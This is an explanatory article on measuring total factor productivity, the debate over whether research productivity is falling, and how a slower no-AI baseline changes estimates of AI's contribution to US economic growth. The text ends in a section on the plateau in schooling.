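# Productivity growth without AI: slowing research productivity and the counterfactual in AI growth forecasts

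## What total factor productivity is and why a forecast needs a path without AI

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount an economy produces per combined unit of labour and capital. When TFP rises, the same workers with the same machines and buildings produce more, and economists generally treat its growth as the closest available measure of technological progress. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth therefore tend to depend on how much faster TFP will rise because of AI. To estimate that difference, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast TFP would rise without AI.

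Suppose that TFP in the United States grows by 1 percent a year from 2025 to 2050, about its recent pace. AI may have added nothing, or TFP growth might have dropped to 0.7 percent without it, in which case AI added 0.3 percentage points a year. The statistics would be the same in both cases, and better measurement would not distinguish them, because no one can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. A forecaster has to estimate that growth, and any error in the estimate causes an error of the same size in the estimate of AI's contribution.

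### How economists calculate TFP

Economists calculate TFP growth by subtraction, a procedure they call growth accounting. They start with the growth of output, take away the part that extra labour and extra capital can account for, and credit TFP with the remainder. (Its other name is the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow.) Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, write it as

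d ln TFP = d ln Y − s_L · d ln L − s_K · d ln K

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, and "d ln" stands for a growth rate. The weights s_L and s_K are the shares of income that go to labour and capital, conventionally about 60 and 40 percent in the United States. Income shares can serve as weights because firms in a competitive market pay for an extra hour of work, or an extra machine, roughly what it adds to output.

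In 2025, for example, output in US private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent, labour input 1.1 percent and capital input 2.7 percent, according to *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), an annual release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). With weights of 60 percent on labour and 40 percent on capital, the inputs together grew 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.7 percent. That leaves roughly 0.9 percent for TFP. BLS, which uses unrounded data and updates the weights every year, reports 0.8 percent.

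Labour productivity, a more familiar measure than TFP, is output per hour worked. It grew 2.2 percent in 2025. BLS attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to more capital per hour, 0.4 to a more educated and experienced workforce and 0.8 to TFP (the parts don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding). A firm that buys better equipment for its staff can raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

GDP per person is output divided by the whole population, including children and pensioners, so it also depends on how many people work and for how long.

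TFP growth of 1 percent a year raises output per worker by more than 1 percent, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the formula above implies that growth in output per worker equals TFP growth divided by labour's share, which is 1.0 / 0.6, or 1.67 percent. If the labour force also grows 0.33 percent a year, GDP grows 2 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume these numbers for an American economy without AI.

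### What else ends up in the residual

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes any errors in measuring output, labour and capital, and much that has nothing to do with technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, repeat an old description of it as "a measure of our ignorance".

Capacity utilisation causes much of the short-run error in measured TFP. When demand is strong, firms run their existing machines for longer, so output rises while the measured stock of capital does not, and TFP appears to jump. In a slump it appears to fall. TFP growth is erratic from year to year for this and other reasons. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which republishes the BLS data, TFP grew 3.9 percent in 2021, shrank 1.1 percent in 2022, and grew 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent in the following three years. Swings this large could obscure a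 change of 0.3 percentage points in the underlying rate for years. Averages over a decade are less affected. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that adjusts for utilisation, and Baily and colleagues find that it shows much the same acceleration in the late 1990s as the unadjusted one.

Quality change is harder to correct for. If a new phone costs more than last year's, statisticians must decide how much of the difference is inflation and how much reflects a better phone. If they overestimate inflation, they underestimate output and TFP. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, points out that GDP largely omits free digital services, and that the accounts treat much of what firms spend on redesigning work around a new technology as a running cost, although it is an investment. This understates TFP growth early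 in a technology's life.

The residual can also change without any new invention. TFP rises when workers and capital move to more productive firms, as when supermarkets replaced small grocers, and is lower when they stay at less productive ones. Government-owned infrastructure, such as roads, also affects TFP. National accounts give this infrastructure a return of almost zero, according to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Aaron Betz, 2025), a presentation from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for Congress. CBO estimates that an additional dollar of it raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents on average, and in its models the gain appears as higher productivity.

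TFP is still useful for judging AI, but a change of a few tenths of a point over a few years is weak evidence about technology.

### The American record

American productivity grew quickly from the 1920s to the early 1970s. The evidence for the early part of that period comes largely from studies of particular industries. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright documented rapid productivity gains in manufacturing, electricity and railways during the 1920s and 1930s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes TFP figures that begin in 1948.

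| Period | TFP growth, percent a year | Sector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.16 | Business | Baily and colleagues |
| 1973–1995 | 0.52 | Business | Baily and colleagues |
| 1995–2004 | 1.65 | Business | Baily and colleagues |
| 2004–2023 | 0.64 | Private nonfarm business | Baily and colleagues |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | Private nonfarm business | BLS |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | Private nonfarm business | BLS |

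Nearly all of the 1970s slowdown came from TFP. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.79 points, from 3.34 to 1.55 percent a year, and TFP growth fell by 1.64 points. Economists have blamed oil prices, regulation, weaker research spending and the completion of the interstate highways, among other things, but Baily and colleagues conclude that no consensus has emerged. They find far more agreement about the revival of 1995 to 2004, which they attribute mainly to information technology. TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew more than 10 percent a year in that period, then 2.2 percent a year after 2004, when much of its high-volume production had moved abroad.

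TFP growth has averaged 1 percent or less since then, but the choice of years to average matters. Growth averaged 0.6 percent in 2007–2019 and 1.0 percent in 2019–2025, a larger difference than the 0.3 points on which the example at the start depends. According to Betz, CBO takes a weighted average over 25 years and then adds the effects of anything that departs a lot from that history.

### General-purpose technologies and the two percent trend

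The revival of the 1990s is a standard example of what a general-purpose technology can do. Syverson (2026) defines one as having many applications across all sorts of production. He gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples, and calls AI plausibly the newest. Such technologies usually improve for decades and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them, but the gains can be slow to arrive. Sytsma recounts that American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after owners began redesigning the factory floor instead of simply replacing steam engines with motors.

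Over the very long run, however, these technologies are hard to see in the growth rate. American GDP per person has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, the car and the computer, according to Wynne and Derr in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. In *AI and Economic Growth*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) suggests this is because ideas get harder to find and each big technology runs into diminishing returns, so the economy needs the next one just to stay on trend. By that logic, growth might slow without AI, and AI might keep the 2 percent trend going for another 50 years.

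This is one reading of the chart. The trend would look just as steady if electricity and computers had each offset a decline in growth, or if growth had many small sources and no single technology mattered much, so the path without a given technology is unknown for the past as well. The trend is also for income per person, which has been steadier than TFP. Jones himself calls a continuation of 2 percent growth the worst case, and thinks AI will change the economy profoundly over 25 years. But other economists take seriously the possibility that AI will only maintain the trend. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note that smaller boosts from other sources could cancel AI's contribution to productivity.

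### Levels, rates and log points

Claims about AI and growth often confuse level effects with growth effects. Suppose AI makes the economy 3 percent more productive over ten years and then improves nothing further. Annual growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. This is a level effect, and it leaves the economy 3 percent richer than it would have been. A growth effect would add 0.3 points every year indefinitely, so the gap would keep widening. The two might be indistinguishable in ten years of data. Wynne and Derr work through a level effect in which AI adds 0.3 points a year for a decade, and find GDP per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher.

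Percent and percentage points are also easy to confuse. If TFP growth goes from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year, the growth rate has risen by 5 percent but by only 0.05 percentage points. A headline about a "5 percent boost to growth" could mean this or a rise of 5 percentage points, which is a hundred times larger.

Economists often measure gaps that build up over decades in log points. A log point is a hundredth of a natural-log unit and is close to 1 percent when changes are small. If TFP is 100 in 2025, by 2050 it reaches 128.2 with growth of 1 percent a year and 119.1 with growth of 0.7 percent. The gap is 7.7 percent of the lower figure or 7.2 percent of the higher one, but it is 7.4 log points whichever figure is the base. Log gaps also add up, so a forecaster can divide one among several causes with no remainder.

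### The no-AI path, the shortfall and the offset

The no-AI path is the course TFP or GDP would take if AI contributed nothing. In the example, it ends at 119.1. The shortfall is the gap between a slowing no-AI path and a path on which TFP keeps growing at its present percentage rate. In the example, that gap reaches 7.4 log points by 2050. The offset is the part of the shortfall that AI's contribution closes.

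If AI adds 5 log points to TFP by 2050, it offsets about two thirds of the shortfall, and measured TFP grows 0.9 percent a year. An observer who assumed that TFP would have grown 1 percent a year without AI would find it 2.4 log points lower than expected and might conclude that AI had failed. If AI adds 10 log points, it offsets the whole shortfall, and TFP grows 1.1 percent a year. TFP is then 2.6 log points higher than the same observer expected, so the observer would credit AI with only about a quarter of its actual contribution.

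The choice of path matters over short periods too, when AI's contribution is small. Korinek and colleagues measure all their results against a no-AI path on which TFP grows 1 percent a year, a rate they base on the postwar record. In their most cautious scenario, AI leaves TFP 0.7 percent above that path in 2030. If they had assumed growth of 0.8 percent a year from 2024 instead, the no-AI path would be about 1.2 percent lower by 2030, and TFP would fall short of the original path even with AI's contribution. In the scenario with the largest effect, AI raises TFP by 13.4 percent, so lowering growth on the no-AI path by 0.2 percentage points a year hardly matters.

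### Fewer workers or slower TFP

GDP growth can slow because the labour force grows more slowly or because output per worker does, and forecasts often don't distinguish the two. In the economy without AI described earlier, GDP grows 2 percent a year. If the labour force stops growing and TFP growth holds at 1 percent, GDP growth eventually settles at 1.67 percent, and output per worker grows as fast as before. If instead the labour force keeps growing and TFP growth falls to 0.7 percent, GDP growth settles at 1.5 percent, and growth in output per worker falls from 1.67 to 1.17 percent. Slower TFP growth is much worse for living standards, and it is the cause of the shortfall.

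Official projections such as CBO (2026) include both an ageing population, which CBO expects to hold back the supply of labour over the coming decade, and wider use of generative AI, which it expects to speed up productivity growth. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labour force falls from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036. Growth in potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, slows from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8 percent in 2031–2036. CBO attributes this slowdown to slower growth in potential output per member of the labour force rather than to ageing. Output per worker differs from TFP because it also depends on capital.

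The workforce also affects TFP, although the arithmetic treats them separately. In CBO's treatment of the recent surge in immigration, as Betz describes it, the new workers lower TFP for about five years because they are younger and less educated than average, while the scientists and engineers among them slowly raise innovation over ten years. The workforce's effect on TFP could be far larger over longer periods. Ideas come from people, as Jones puts it, and a population that stops growing may eventually stop supplying more researchers. That would slow TFP growth in any economy where each further gain takes more research than the last.

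## Research productivity and the evidence that it is falling

Most of the debate over whether each gain in productivity takes more research than the last starts from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (the Jones is Charles Jones). As Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, observes, they set out to test some growth models, but the paper is better known for a striking fact: in one field after another, further improvement takes more and more research. Their starting point is an identity:

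growth rate of technology = research productivity × research input

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the amount of research used to produce it. If TFP grows 1.5 percent a year with 100,000 researchers and decades later grows at the same rate with 200,000, research productivity has halved, even if the researchers are as capable as before.

Ideas have no natural unit, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts anything that raises technology by a given percentage as one idea. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

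Many growth models, including Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, assume that research productivity is constant. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If research productivity falls, growth holds steady only while research input keeps rising.

### Measuring research input

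Statistics usually record research spending, which covers equipment and materials as well as people. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

Dividing research spending by consumer prices, the usual correction for inflation, would bias the measure of research productivity. Suppose 1,000 researchers keep technology growing 2 percent a year for 35 years. The economy is then about twice as rich, and the researchers' pay has doubled after inflation, which doubles research spending. Research productivity would appear to have halved, although the same number of researchers produce the same growth. Dividing spending by wages gives 1,000 researchers at both the start and the end.

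Wages also correct roughly for talent. If laboratories expand by hiring less able people at lower pay, each new hire counts as less than one researcher. But the share of people who attend college has risen, so the average graduate may have become less able. In that case the earnings series understates the rise in pay for a graduate of given ability, and research input has grown less than it seems. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tests the effect of adding a percentage point a year to wage growth. Research productivity in the American economy then falls 4.1 percent a year instead of a little over 5. With GDP per person in place of the college wage, it falls 4.4 percent a year.

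### The American economy as a whole

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research output as average TFP growth in each decade from the 1930s through the 1990s and in 2000–2014. They measure research input as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but includes software, books and films. Research input grew 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. To keep TFP growth constant, the United States would have had to double its research input that often, but it doubled it about every 16 years.

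Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research input, so the finding doesn't depend much on the slowdown in TFP growth. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, TFP growth hardly changed, and research productivity still fell by a factor of 1.7. Errors in measuring research input could matter a lot, but a simple count of American researchers gives much the same trend as the spending data. American companies also use discoveries made abroad, but the decline would be about as large or larger if foreign researchers were included, since the number of researchers in OECD countries has more than tripled since 1981.

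One theoretical objection to using totals is that a growing economy may make more products. If 20 times as many researchers work on 20 times as many products, each product has the same number of researchers as before and could improve as fast as ever, so research productivity per product would be constant. Several growth theorists proposed models of this kind in the late 1990s, and Bloom and colleagues carried out their case studies largely to test them.

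### Moore's law, step by step

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is the clearest of the case studies because transistors are easy to count and the trend lasted for decades.

Doubling every two years means continuously compounded growth of ln 2 / 2, or about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues use this rate as research output for every year from 1971 to 2014. To measure research input, they add up R&D spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, then divide by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, research input rose 18-fold over the period.

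If research input in 1971 is 1, research productivity was 35 / 1 = 35 that year and 35 / 18 = 1.9 in 2014. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed at 35, the research done in 2014 would have produced growth of 18 × 35, or 630 percent a year, and the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled every 40 days.

It is difficult to decide which research to count. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of its later R&D may have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's R&D by the semiconductor share of its patents, research input rises 8-fold instead of 18-fold. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, mostly because Intel was a young company that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Leaving out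 R&D from the early years would exaggerate the decline in research productivity, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include once-prominent firms such as Fairchild. Even with the 8-fold rise in research input, research productivity falls 4.8 percent a year.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole because chips improved far faster, as companies kept increasing their research to meet demand. Relative to the improvement achieved, the decline was much smaller for chips. Each 1 percent improvement in chips lowered research productivity by about 0.2 percent, whereas each 1 percent rise in TFP lowered it by more than 3 percent.

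### Crops, medicine and company accounts

Bloom and colleagues find similar declines in most other places they look.

| Area | Period | Output of research | Rise in research input (factor) | Fall in research productivity (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | TFP growth | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23 | 52 |
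| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | US approvals per year | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5 | 5 |
| Listed companies | Three decades from 1980–2015 | Sales growth | 4 | 9 |

The crop figures include only research on breeding and genetic modification. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall in research productivity for corn from a factor of 52 to a factor of 12. For cotton, it turns a decline into a rise of 1.3 percent a year, the only increase in the paper's summary of its results.

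For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research input by the number of scientific publications on each disease, because data on spending by disease are hard to find. This measure is rough, and the results vary a lot. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of 1.2 when all publications are counted, but by a factor of 4.8 when only those on clinical trials are counted. By the clinical trial measure, productivity rose until the mid-1980s, when each publication was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and then fell to just over one year by 2006. Research productivity for new drugs fell by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then partly recovered.

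The company data cover more of the economy than the chip and crop studies, but they are weaker evidence because they are harder to interpret. Among 469 listed American companies tracked across three decades, research productivity fell 11 percent a year. This figure excludes decades in which a company's sales shrank, though including them changes little. A bigger problem may be that companies usually grow more slowly as they mature, whatever happens to their research. Research productivity fell by more than research input rose, so growth must have slowed, and some of that slowdown could be due to the companies maturing.

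### Why research might get harder

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Romer has called this the fishing-out effect. In a 2018 interview, he accepted that Charles Jones was probably right about diminishing returns of some kind.

Research productivity may also be falling because researchers must learn more before they can make a discovery. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) highlights this argument, from the economist Benjamin Jones's 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers need longer to reach its frontier. They either start inventing later or specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown. On this account, research can get more expensive even if good ideas remain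 plentiful. However, he connected these trends to economic growth through a model and did not show directly that they had slowed it.

Other explanations have less to do with the nature of discovery. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on defending their market position. Pharmaceutical companies may be repeating each other's failures. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that as research has expanded, it has drawn in people less suited to it, which temporarily lowers average productivity. If causes like these explain much of the past decline, it needn't continue at the same rate.

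### Percentages or amounts

In September 2021 Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published a critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Their main objection is that the result depends on what effect each idea is assumed to have. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 with 18 times as many researchers.

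In their hypothetical example, wheat yields start at 100 bushels an acre and grow 3 percent a year. Growth slows gradually to 2 percent over 40 years, while the number of researchers stays the same. Measured by percentage growth, research productivity falls by a third. But the annual gain in yields increases from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4, so measured in bushels, research productivity rises 80 percent.

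Guzey and colleagues also point out that the original paper is inconsistent. It measures medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises linearly, but it measures progress in crop yields and TFP in percentages, although by their reading these have risen linearly too. (Whether TFP growth is linear is a separate statistical question.) If researchers choose the unit to match the historical trend, measured research output hardly changes, so research productivity must fall whenever research input rises.

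The four original authors replied the same month. They agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they had focused on exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards. They argued that if productivity has grown only linearly despite exponential growth in research, exponential growth in productivity is certainly getting harder to achieve.

This is a good answer, at least for forecasting, because the no-AI path depends on how much research it takes to keep TFP growing at a given percentage rate, and the critique gives no reason to think that amount has stayed constant. The choice of unit also matters less outside the chip industry. If TFP has risen by the same amount each year since 1950 while research input has grown several-fold, research productivity has fallen in absolute as well as percentage terms. The critics are right, though, that the decline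 doesn't show that good ideas are scarcer in the ordinary sense.

Their objection to TFP itself is stronger. American TFP fell about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy had lower TFP in 2019 than in 1970, although its GDP per person had doubled. TFP is clearly a poor measure of invention, but it is still what a TFP forecast has to predict. If forces other than research move it so much, changes in research input may predict future TFP less well than the identity suggests.

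Guzey and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would eliminate the decline in chip research productivity. They started with the 8-fold rise in research that Bloom and colleagues get by weighting R&D by patents. If half of semiconductor research was no longer about packing more transistors onto a chip, the rise was only 4-fold. If the average researcher also produced a quarter as many ideas, because the best people had gone into software, effective research didn't rise at all. Finally, if ageing companies made their researchers half as effective, it fell by half.

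The first step uses data, but the critics acknowledge that the other three are guesses. They call it extremely unlikely that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant. The exercise still shows that the factor of 18 is imprecise. The most important guess is the talent adjustment. Dividing by wages already partly adjusts for talent, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because researchers' pay varies less than their output.

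### More patents, but no faster growth

Bloom and colleagues compare research spending directly with growth, so their results don't show whether researchers are producing fewer ideas or the ideas are contributing less to the economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how spending leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents as a proxy for ideas.

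One study matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Earlier work relied heavily on listed companies, whose share of domestic patents fell from 63 percent to 55 percent over the period. The wider data show the same puzzle as the earlier work, in that R&D spending tripled after inflation while sales per worker grew no faster.

The first step seems to have held up well. Patents per dollar of R&D fell among listed companies but rose across all firms. To account for changes in patent quality, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms' patents, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to R&D, even among listed companies. They adjusted R&D for consumer prices. Adjusting for wages, which rose faster, would make research input grow more slowly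 and patents per unit of research rise even more, so this choice can't explain why their result differs from that of Bloom and colleagues.

They then found that when a given firm spent 10 percent more on research, it got about 2.6 percent more patents on average in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. These are correlations, but they give no sign that an extra dollar of research has become less productive. They also looked for a general decline in patenting that changes in research spending couldn't explain, and found a statistically significant one in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

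In the second step, Fort and colleagues compared each firm's growth in sales per worker over five years with the growth in its stock of patents. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also tended to raise sales per worker faster, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. The growth that patents did not explain declined, and it was especially low after 2002. They conclude that firms' own innovation still contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago, and that something else is holding growth back.

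Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as the authors say. Many inventions are never patented, and these may be the ones that are getting harder to find. The kind of invention being patented has also changed, with manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents falling from 73 to 12 percent. Software and machine tool patents may not represent similar amounts of progress.

The analysis also compares growth in sales per worker with *percentage* growth in the patent stock, which makes its results easier to reconcile with those of Bloom and colleagues. If that relationship is steady, a firm with 1,000 patents needs 100 new ones to get the boost that a firm with 100 patents gets from 10. Each new patent therefore adds less to growth as the stock builds up, and a firm may need to keep expanding its research to sustain the same growth, even if patents per dollar are rising.

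The analysis also links a firm's growth only to its own patents. Much of the value of an invention comes from other firms copying it or building on it. If ideas now spread less, the loss would show up in the part of growth that patents don't explain, which is the part that fell. Fort and colleagues raise this possibility. Their results are strong evidence against a shortage of patentable inventions, but they don't show that research as a whole produces as much growth per dollar as it used to.

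### What each explanation means for a forecast

The dispute is over whether ideas are getting harder to find, ideas are producing less growth, or economists are measuring research input badly.

Mismeasurement could make the decline look steeper than it is, but probably can't account for all of it. Even if research input in the United States had grown only half as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, research productivity would still have fallen almost 3 percent a year. It would have held steady only if effective research input had shrunk by nearly half since the 1930s, which is very hard to believe.

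A forecast can also be reasonably accurate despite a fair amount of error in measuring research. If half the measured growth in research is illusory, past productivity growth needed less additional research than it seemed to, but future research spending will presumably overstate real research in the same way. The two errors roughly cancel if the forecaster uses the same measure throughout. They matter more if the forecaster estimates the decline in research productivity from spending and then projects the number of researchers, or adds AI systems to the total as if they were people.

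If ideas are producing less growth, the reason may lie in how the economy uses them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that they may instead have become harder to sell. Weaker competition, regulation or slower spread between firms could all have this effect. Recent TFP growth would already reflect such problems, so a forecaster would have no reason to expect a further slowdown unless they got worse. More research might also help less than expected. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws the contrast for AI. If falling gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large supply of artificial researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the constraint is elsewhere, they may produce many more ideas without much more growth. (One of the authors of the patent study, Nathan Goldschlag, works at the organisation.)

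If ideas are getting harder to find, TFP growth without AI depends on how fast research input can keep growing. But a forecaster can't assume that research productivity will keep falling 5 percent a year. It fell that fast partly because research expanded quickly and used up opportunities. If research input grows more slowly, research productivity should fall more slowly too, though TFP growth would still decline.

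## Why falling research productivity implies slower growth

The American economy kept growing while research productivity fell because, as Bloom and colleagues found, large increases in research effort offset the decline. A forecast of slower growth therefore depends on a further claim, that research will not go on expanding as fast as it did. The whole argument runs:

1. Each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last.
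2. TFP has kept growing at a fairly steady percentage rate because research input has grown.
3. Research input will grow more slowly in future.
4. Therefore TFP growth will fall.

Few economists dispute that research has expanded, but it is less clear whether its growth is slowing and, if so, how far and how fast TFP growth would fall as a result.

### The idea production function

Growth economists combine the first two claims in an idea production function, an equation that links the growth of technology to research input and to the level technology has already reached. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a version that, with a constant added to set the scale, reads

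g = ν · R^λ · A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of technology, here TFP.
- R is research input.
- A is the level technology has reached.
- ν is the constant that sets the scale.
- λ describes how much extra research adds at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces twice the growth. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work and the gain is smaller.
- β describes how quickly further percentage gains get harder. If β is 3, each 1 percent rise in TFP cuts the growth that a given amount of research produces by about 3 percent.

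The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. For g to stay constant, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at a rate n, then R^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives λn = βg, or

g = λn / β

Korinek and colleagues take λ = 1 and β = 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues. With those values, research input growth of 4.3 percent a year, the American average since the 1930s, supports TFP growth of about 1.4 percent a year, while research input growth of 1 percent supports only about 0.3 percent. To keep TFP growing 1 percent a year, research input has to grow 3.1 percent a year.

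Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research people choose to do, but the long-run rate depends only on how fast research input grows, not on how much research there is. If a country permanently doubles its research, and research then grows at its old rate, TFP growth doubles at first. Because technology is advancing faster, further gains get harder sooner, and growth drifts back to λn/β. With the values above, the lasting result is a level effect, with TFP about 25 percent higher than it would have been.

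Total research matters, rather than research per person, because any number of people can use an idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. More researchers can therefore raise everyone's income, however large the population. But the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population.

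### Why the decline takes decades

If research growth dropped from 4.3 to 1 percent tomorrow, TFP growth would not drop from 1.4 to 0.3 percent with it. Just as many researchers would be at work as the day before, on problems that were hardly any harder. Taking logs of the idea production function and differentiating gives the speed of the change:

(dg/dt) / g = λn − βg

TFP growth initially changes by 1.0 − 4.3 = −3.3 percent a year, so it falls from 1.39 to about 1.34 percent in the first year. The decline then slows, because research productivity falls more slowly when technology advances more slowly. TFP growth takes about 21 years to fall halfway to its new long-run rate, and it is still 0.6 percent after 50 years.

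How quickly growth slows depends heavily on β. In Jones's examples, growth starts at 2 percent and the long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway, to 1.5 percent, if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and about 200 years if β is 0.2. The value of λ matters too. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) considers what would have happened if the share of workers in research had stopped rising in 1950. With its middle estimate of the returns to research, productivity fifty years later would have been 32 percent below trend if λ is 1 but only 17 percent below if λ is a quarter.

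### Steady growth that need not last

The steady 2 percent trend in American income per person may be temporary, according to Jones's 2002 paper. He distinguishes a balanced growth path, which an economy can follow forever, from a constant growth path, on which growth is just as steady but depends on something that must eventually stop rising. For example, an economy could grow steadily for a long time by investing a larger share of its income every year, but growth would slow once the share stopped rising.

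He argues that the United States has been on such a path, with schooling and research rising. Between 1950 and 1993, the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain grew 4.8 percent a year, while employment there grew only 1.2 percent a year. He divided the growth of output per hour among its sources to estimate how much these increases contributed. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, repeated the exercise with data to 2007, and Jones did a rougher version in 2022.

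| Source of growth, percentage points a year | Jones 2002, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones 2022, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education and skill | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growing population or labour force | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first two columns refer to output per hour and the last to GDP per person. "Everything else" in the last column consists of 0.2 points from a rise in the share of people with jobs, mostly because more women took paid jobs, and 0.3 points from a better match between people and jobs as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Jones describes the 0.3-point estimate as very uncertain.

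In all three accounts only population growth can continue indefinitely, and it supplied about a fifth of the total or less. If everything else stopped, growth in living standards would eventually fall from 2 percent a year to 0.3 percent. (The three accounts measure technology by how much it raises output per worker, so 0.3 percent here corresponds to only about 0.2 percent in conventional TFP.)

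These accounts show what the theory implies about the past but aren't independent evidence that it is right. In the two earlier ones, the strength of the link between research and technology is chosen so that research explains all of the growth in technology. Older studies that treated research as a kind of capital found a much smaller contribution. In 1989, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 0.2 points a year. Jones points out that this estimate leaves out federally funded research and assumes that past research loses value over time. Without those two choices, he gets a range of 0.6 to 1.9 points from the same kind of calculation. His own figures of 1.3 to 1.5 points fall in the upper half of that range.

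He also calculated that if a quarter of growth came from sources outside the model, the rise in education and in the share of workers in research would still account for at least 60 percent of growth. If the true share of workers in research had grown only half as fast as the data suggest, the two would account for 75 percent. The data are imperfect. The official American definition of research would probably have excluded the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, who had no degrees. But companies have also moved informal tinkering into research departments over the years, which makes the measured increase in research too large.

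### How close the limits are

Education seems to have reached its limit already. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but more recent cohorts have got no more. About 85 percent of young people finish high school and about a third finish a four-year college, and Jones reports that both figures have been flat since the 1990s. In *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, Fernald (2016) expected GDP per person to grow well under 1 percent a year in the longer run, largely because of this plateau in education and an ageing population.

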